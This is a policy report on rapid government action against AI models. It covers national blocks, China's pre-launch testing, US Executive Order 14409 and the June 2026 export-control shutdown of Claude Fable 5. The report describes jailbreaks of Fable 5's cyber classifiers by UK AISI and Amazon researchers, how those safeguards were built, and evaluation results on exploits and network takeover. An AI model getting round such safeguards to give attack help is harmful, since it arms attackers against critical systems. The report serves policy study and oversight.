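| DeepSeek, South Korea | R1 announcement, 20 January 2025 | 15 February 2025 | 26 | Recommendation, which the company accepted |
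| Grok, Indonesia | Start of the AI Forensics sample, 25 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 16 | National block |
| Grok, Malaysia | Start of the AI Forensics sample, 25 December 2025 | 11 January 2026 | 17 | National block |

The starting events differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The Grok dates are especially imprecise, because the misuse may have begun before the researchers started collecting posts. Still, all five restrictions came within four weeks, under existing powers.

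Verification took little of that time, although it was the slowest step in the invented water-utility case. The Garante could establish much of its case against DeepSeek by reading a privacy policy and opening a website. Officials in Jakarta could see the images Grok was producing. None of these regulators had to judge whether a model gave an attacker meaningful help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The cases are strong evidence that a government can decide and issue an order within days, but they provide very little evidence of how quickly it could confirm a dangerous capability.

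A national block also works better against some harms than others. Stopping a company from processing Italians' data protects them if the company mishandles it. But blocking a model that helps people attack water utilities does little for Italian utilities, because attackers in other countries can still use it. To counter that danger, a government needs the developer to restrict the model everywhere, and the developer's home government is much better placed to demand this than a foreign regulator.

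### China's approval before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include general-purpose chatbots. Formally this is a filing requirement, but in practice a provider needs the regulator's acceptance before opening such a service to the public.

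A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the assessment should test. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The provider can run the tests itself or hire someone else, and officials may test the service too.

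These are mainly tests of content. A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be alarming for working instructions for a weapon. A pass rate on a fixed set of questions is also weak evidence of whether a determined attacker could find a universal jailbreak.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and applicants have commonly waited months. Separate rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the documents are complete. The first approvals came quickly. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Measures took effect, although it had unveiled the product in March.

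After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to fix a violation within a set time and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have technical measures taken against foreign services that break the rules. Providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms on request. When a Chinese chatbot opens to the public, the regulator already has a file on it and a responsible company to contact.

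## April to early June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the US executive order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it turned out to be unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it found nearly all of them without human guidance.

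One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Both have been fixed, and Anthropic has described them publicly, so outsiders can check them. For many of the others, it published only cryptographic fingerprints, which will let it prove later what it knew. Until it does, outsiders have only the company's word for the figure of "thousands".

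A model like this helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair flaws or exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave selected defenders access under a programme called Project Glasswing. They included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted better safeguards before it offered models of this class to everyone, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. In October 2026, it announced that Glasswing members would move into a larger programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

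### UK AISI's evaluation

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provides the best outside evidence on Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, so UK AISI also tested the model on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

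Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (three successes are compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%), but they show that the attack was possible. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker who let it process more might do better.

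The simulation was easier than a real attack in other ways. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how it would handle the equipment itself.

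These results were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes UK AISI's May report on a newer version, which solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but no model had solved "Cooling Tower" before. The speed of the change matters to a government as much as the scores, because a review of one version may not apply to the version customers are using a month later.

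### The change of position in Washington

The Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era reporting duty and presented the renaming of CAISI as a break with regulation, but by early May 2026 it was considering reviews of its own. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, attributes the reversal to concern about Mythos and wider fears about cyberattacks and misuse. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) gives Mythos a smaller role, reporting that officials were already working on AI policy and that Mythos made them speed up.

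The White House was also in an awkward position. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Now Anthropic was deciding who could use Mythos, a tool that might expose weaknesses in banks, power grids and the government's own networks. In April, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, discussed Mythos and other topics with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

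Senior officials disagreed about whether models should need approval before release. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after they had "been proven safe", like a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied a power to block a model's release. Wiles then wrote that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took this as a sign that an FDA-style regime was unlikely.

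David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but still advised the president, opposed restrictions on American developers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* reports his prediction that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. If he was right, holding back an American model would gain only a little time, and the government would do better to use that time to fix American systems. But defenders need early access to a strong model to find the flaws in those systems, so even by this argument the government has a reason to seek access before release.

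### The CAISI agreements of 5 May

While this argument went on, CAISI extended its voluntary testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements announced on 5 May in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, testing models before and after release and often with safeguards reduced or removed.

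The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use secret knowledge of attack methods without revealing it to the developer. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST did not describe the changed terms, and its announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a launch.

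A former federal official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that the government also wanted to depend less on developers when it tested models. The official said companies had done "a lot of hand holding" by explaining what they expected a model to do, but agencies now felt ready to test models themselves.

### The order that Trump declined to sign

The White House planned to go further with an executive order, and invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing on 21 May. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, with some executives already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had called Trump that morning to say he worried that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime and help China catch up. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects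 of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

Companies were divided over the order. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks as key figures in the lobbying against it, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI was said to support it. Trump also faced pressure from his own side. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to make testing mandatory.

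Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order within two weeks, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump approved a revised text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day as Executive Order 14409.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies completed the framework in August.

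Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes this designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

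Officials can't apply a capability threshold until somebody has tested the model, which the 2023 computation threshold didn't require. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the criteria, because the criteria are classified. The public also gets no chance to comment on them, although it usually can comment on a federal standard. Secrecy does have a benefit, since developers can't train a model to do well or badly on a test they haven't seen.

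Under clause (b)(i), a developer may ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is covered, but is not required to.

Under clause (b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The clause also calls for safeguards against insiders who might leak or steal the model.

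Clause (b)(iii) lets the developer and the government together select "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This resembles Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic chose its own partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that the clause gives officials a way to favour some organisations over others, because those left off the list may be less prepared for new attacks.

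Clause (c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, in a post quoted by the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause is narrower than that, because it stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence but doesn't prohibit a licence based on another law. Section 5, as printed in the Federal Register, preserves agencies' existing legal authority.

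### What the 30 days are counted from

Clause (b)(ii) counts the 30-day window back from the day developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the government getting access first, followed by selected partners. Press and legal summaries often describe the window as 30 days before public release, including those in WIRED, The Record and a law-firm briefing, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

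For example, if a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's window can open on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. On the mistaken reading, it would open on 1 September, the day the partners got the model. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public at all, so a window counted back from public release would never have opened.

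The order sets no length for the partner stage. If a developer gave the model to partners on Monday and to everyone else on Tuesday, the two readings would be only a day apart. The period of "up to" 30 days also has no minimum, so a developer that allowed two days of access would still comply.

### From 90 days to 30

The abandoned May draft counted from the same point but allowed up to 90 days. According to The Record, industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult, the only other notable difference found by BGR, a lobbying firm. The draft was already voluntary and contained the clause on licensing. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump then signed practically the same document.

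The shorter window makes it easier for companies to take part. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now cooperate without delaying new models. His claim is plausible if the government can test while the developer finishes its own checks. Under a 90-day window, reviews would soon have overlapped. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who counted six model releases in one three-month period, and they doubt that CAISI had the resources to review that many.

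A 14-day window would have been difficult for testers, because a setup fault like the one that forced a full rerun of the o1 tests in 2024 could use up much of it. Thirty days gives them more time, but UK AISI's experience with Mythos suggests that even a thorough review may soon be out of date.

### The case for a voluntary review limited to cyber

The White House science office argued that oversight of all new models would chill free speech and innovation. There are also practical reasons to start with cybersecurity. Early access to a model can remove part of the danger, because maintainers can often patch the software flaws it finds before anyone else has the model. Early access offers no comparable fix when a model gives dangerous help with biology. Another reason is that the NSA already employs people who understand cyberattacks.

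Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, argue that without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. If a serious attack then occurred, they expect that a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. This is a good argument for a settled procedure, though it doesn't show that the procedure has to be voluntary. Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the order's aims but wanted to make reporting and monitoring mandatory.

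The review may be less voluntary in practice than it looks. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order* that it could also face criticism if its model later damaged national security. These pressures work best on companies that sell to the government or care about its goodwill, and would do less to persuade a developer that expected an unfavourable result from the review.

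The limit to cyber capabilities excludes the biological and chemical dangers that CAISI also studies. The scope within cybersecurity is uncertain too. Sacks said participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with a meaningful jump in ability, such as Mythos, not routine updates. Section 3 contains no such rule, so the NSA Director could designate an update that crossed the threshold.

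Besides the risk that major developers would decline to take part, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and relies on money that Congress has already provided. For example, the order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for 2027. The order also did not make clear which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark, or with what resources. The Service added that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

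### Access without a power to stop a release

Suppose a developer joins the framework, and on the twentieth day NSA testers discover that its new model can break into well-defended networks. The testers can warn the developer, ask it to wait, and help choose the partners who will start patching. If the developer still decides to release the model on schedule, section 3 gives the testers no way to stop the release.

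The framework in Section 3 also covers only access before a release. It has no procedure for emergencies that begin afterward, as many do, such as a jailbreak found the next day. CAISI can assess a released model under its own agreements, but those don't let it order a withdrawal. An official who wanted to restrict a model against its developer's wishes therefore had to use a power outside the order. The administration used export controls against Claude Fable 5 within ten days of the signing, seven weeks before the voluntary framework was due.

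## 9 to 12 June 2026: the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected cyber defenders. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both, and within five hours users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic has published the time the order arrived, but most accounts of the talks before it come from anonymous sources.

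### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic wrote at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, who received it as an upgrade from Mythos Preview.

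Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes two stages of cyber safeguards. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it flags something suspicious, a second AI system judges whether to block the exchange.

These safeguards restricted access to a very capable model. In a test of writing exploits for known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. When the classifiers worked, Fable 5 users got roughly Opus 4.8's level of help with such tasks, but someone who fully bypassed them could get Mythos 5's.

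### What governments had seen before the launch

UK AISI's testing is the best documented. Its staff tested early versions of Mythos 5 on cyber tasks and found them about as capable as Mythos Preview. The model took over the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It failed the industrial simulation "Cooling Tower", and on a new network with some basic defences it never got past step 21 of 23.

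UK AISI also received the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably make it complete a long one. UK AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing period, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic published the findings on launch day and acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak.

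Officials who read these documents on 9 June therefore knew that experts could partly break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to hold indefinitely. Another jailbreak two days later was alarming only if it unlocked something worse than the launch documents had described.

There is less evidence of American testing. In the launch post, Anthropic described the release of Mythos 5 as a collaboration with the US government but mentioned no American test of Fable 5. The system card has several sections on UK AISI's results and none on a US agency's, though it leaves one outside tester unnamed. Anthropic first mentioned American testing of Fable 5 after the order, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government had helped test the model's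 safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not name an agency or describe what it had shown the testers. The "thousands of hours" of testing it cited were a total for all testers, including its own staff.

On 30 June, Anthropic added that CAISI had tested both the launch safeguards and their replacements, but did not say when. CAISI is the most likely American tester because it had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but that does not prove it tested Fable 5 before the release.

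Unnamed people close to Anthropic also gave two accounts of how the government responded to the planned launch. One told Reuters, in a report carried by the security site teiss, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. The other made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Section 3 of the executive order gave officials no power to approve launches, so "approval" may have meant only that nobody objected. In either account, the government knew about the launch in advance, before it issued the June order.

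### Amazon's warning

Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. How the finding reached the White House is disputed.

Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, gives the most detailed account, citing two people familiar with Amazon. The researchers promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak with White House officials during a pre-arranged call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

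Politico's source, however, said that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback on the model, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks, which is consistent with such a request but doesn't confirm it. Both accounts could be true if officials had first asked Amazon for its general impressions and Jassy then volunteered a particular flaw.

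If officials had asked several companies to examine Fable 5, that would be a form of pre-positioning. The best hint that they had is an Axios report that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. But Axios doesn't name the companies or say whether anyone had asked them to call. They could also have called because news of a jailbreak had spread among companies that used the model or competed with it. The evidence that officials organised the effort is weak, because it consists of one unnamed source and an unexplained cluster of calls.

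There is better evidence that officials improvised once the warning arrived. Jassy had to be referred to Bessent, and the other companies called various officials, which suggests there was no known contact point for such reports. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Several agencies were involved informally, but no public account mentions an agreed severity threshold or an official chosen beforehand to make the decision.

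Officials were partly prepared. They knew the release date, had contacts at Anthropic, and could ask the NSA to look at Amazon's findings straight away. Since about late April, Anthropic had also been working with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the approach behind the executive order. Officials and the company knew each other well enough to talk within hours, but they did not agree.

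### From the warning to the shutdown

The hour of release is inferred from two launch reports, Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They appeared at 1 pm Eastern on Tuesday, so Anthropic probably announced the models then. All times below are Eastern.

| Time | Event | Step | Evidence |
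|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June, about 1 pm | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | | Launch documents; hour inferred from press reports |
| Tuesday to Thursday | Amazon researchers find the jailbreak and tell Anthropic | Detection | Anthropic confirms the finding; unnamed sources for the rest |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon warns officials | Detection ends | Unnamed sources, who differ on the circumstances |
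| Thursday night or Friday | The NSA reviews Amazon's findings | Verification | One unnamed White House official |
| Friday 12 June, before the calls with Amodei | Bessent, Susie Wiles, Sean Cairncross and others meet | Decision | Politico's report |
| Friday, about noon | Officials first try to reach Dario Amodei | Decision | A person close to Anthropic |
| Friday, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Decision | An Anthropic source |
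| Friday, from about 1:15 pm | Amodei joins the first of three calls | Decision | A person close to Anthropic |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | Order | Anthropic's public statement |
| Friday, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Compliance | Axios |

About 81 hours passed between the launch and the shutdown. Detection took up to two and a half days, but the exact time is unknown because nobody has published the hour at which Amazon's researchers first succeeded. Once the warning reached officials, the other four steps took roughly a day.

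Verification is the most surprising of these, because the NSA's review took less than a day, compared with 72 hours in the hypothetical water-utility case. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the agency believed there was sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability. The agency has not published its reasoning, and the official did not describe any comparison with other models, which would have shown how much an attacker stood to gain.

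In its statement on Friday evening, Anthropic claimed to have compared Fable 5 with other public models. It wrote that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. She was a well-qualified outside reader, but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report. On Friday night, the public had Anthropic's detailed account of the flaw and almost no information from the government to compare it with.

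The order came four hours and 21 minutes after the 1 pm demand, and the calls took up some of that time. Anthropic, which had several sales routes to close, then took a little over four and a half hours to comply.

### Persuasion or ultimatum

Officials and people close to Anthropic describe Friday very differently. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, senior officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours". An official gave Axios a similar account and said talks began early on Friday.

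A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Politico that there had been no begging, or even asking. By this account, the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without giving details of the threat. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source familiar with the company also told Fortune the government had not previously mentioned any national security threat.

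The 24-hour figure is hard to fit into the chronology. If Amazon called on Thursday night, as Axios reports, less than a day passed before the letter. Officials would have had to start persuading Anthropic almost as soon as they heard of the jailbreak, before the senior meeting where they settled their response. An earlier call from Jassy would leave more time, and officials may have been counting their own deliberations. The claim of several hours is more plausible, because even the accounts from Anthropic's side include three calls with Amodei between the ultimatum and the end of the day.

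Both sides agree that, before issuing an order, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, and that it did not comply. They disagree about whether Anthropic could have kept the model online by fixing the flaw. David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, wrote on X on Saturday that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but he refused. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks accusing the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

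Sacks gave the fullest account under his own name on the government's side, but he had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic. A real offer to wait for a fix would also be hard to reconcile with a 90-minute deadline, which is enough time to switch a model off but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, which weakens the company's complaint that it lacked details, though it may not have known whether the government meant that flaw or something worse.

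Officials also complained that they could not reach Amodei. They told Politico that the company had first said he was at a "wellness retreat", which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". According to a person close to Anthropic, officials first contacted him around noon, he joined them within about an hour and 15 minutes, and the company offered other senior executives in the meantime. If that timing and the 1 pm ultimatum are both right, the ultimatum's time limit had already started when he joined. Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took part in the three calls. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

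A week later, Trump praised Anthropic's response to the order, in contrast to his officials' complaints about the company. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that he said in an interview that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and responded very quickly. His remark doesn't directly contradict the claim that Anthropic had resisted earlier on the day of the order, but it makes it harder to present the company as generally uncooperative.

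### China and the reasons for the order

On Saturday, Albergotti reported in Semafor, citing one unnamed person, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear how the White House had learned of the access, which organisation was involved, or how it had got in.

Nolan and Financial Express described the same suspicion differently, writing that the group may have used the jailbreak that Amazon found. Albergotti's report, as updated on Saturday evening, is about access to Mythos. A group that had got into Mythos, the restricted model, would not need to jailbreak Fable 5, and better classifiers on Fable 5 would not keep it out of Mythos.

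An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company, and that Anthropic prohibits use from within China. Neither statement establishes whether the access happened.

Lutnick gave his official reason in Friday's letter, which became public only on Monday 15 June, when Reuters saw a copy. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That fear doesn't depend on any such user having already obtained access, and it is consistent with Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specific details.

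Fear of foreign military use, the reason Lutnick gave, explains better than the jailbreak why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to break, so a flaw in Fable 5's classifiers gave officials no new reason to restrict it. The jailbreak may still have prompted the order, since every account of Friday's talks centres on it. The letter also had to fit the legal power behind it, which covers exports, not faulty safeguards.

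### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both models to all destinations and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Under US export rules, giving a foreign person access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign nationals living in the country, including some Anthropic employees.

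The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could block connections from particular countries, as it already did with China, but that would not have been enough, because a German engineer working in Chicago connects from an American address and may pay with an American bank card. The company also could not easily check the nationality of people who reached Fable 5 through products built by other businesses.

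Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers and left its other models running.

Albergotti wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely, while the company described a shutdown it could not avoid. In principle, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online for people who proved their American citizenship, but it would have had to build an identity check that evening for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* later advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality, which suggests that such checks were not yet routine.

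Mythos 5 might have been easier to keep running because its users were a small group of known organisations, though they would still have had to exclude their foreign employees immediately. It is unclear whether officials expected a complete shutdown when they wrote the letter, but the shutdown gave them what they had demanded at 1 pm.

### First reactions

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. It had 54 initial signatories, including company security chiefs and practitioners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Those who signed included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number of signatories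 had grown to about 100 by Monday, including people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and other companies (Fortune, 2026), and to nearly 150 by Tuesday.

The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and adopt an open, scientific process for judging AI risks. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review. They also argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", as SC Media reports. They named several other models that could do similar work, including Kimi, a Chinese model with published weights. If they were right, attackers could turn to those models while defenders lost the newest one. Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models.

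The letter is credible because its signatories defend real systems for a living. But Moussouris is the only one known to have read the Amazon report by that weekend, and the others may have relied on her account or Anthropic's. They also hadn't seen whatever the NSA had concluded.

Officials answered that the company had behaved badly. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's technical staff met with the Commerce Department on Monday amid accusations of "recklessness". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. This criticism concerns the company's response to the warning, so it could be fair even if the flaw was minor.

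One administration official went further, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government before release. Eleven days earlier, Trump had signed an order whose third section disclaimed any mandatory licence. Another person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Sacks denied that the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon played any part. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that developers might now be less open with the government about their models.

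Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment through a transparent process set out in statute. It objected to recalling a widely used model over a narrow jailbreak, and said that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost every frontier release.

Nolan quotes individual politicians abroad who were concerned about dependence on the United States, but no formal protests from allied governments. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put safety regulation ahead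 of building its own AI.

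## Whether export-control law allowed the June order

The Commerce Department can tell a single company, within hours, that it needs a licence for an export. It is much less clear that a developer exports anything when its model generates a response for a foreign user. The order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 depended on this counting as an export, and a customer's lawsuit challenging the order ended before a judge could rule.

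### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technical information, which they call "technology". BIS normally controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for certain exports.

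BIS can send such a letter quickly because it doesn't have to publish a proposal and wait for comments. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the bureau also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them.

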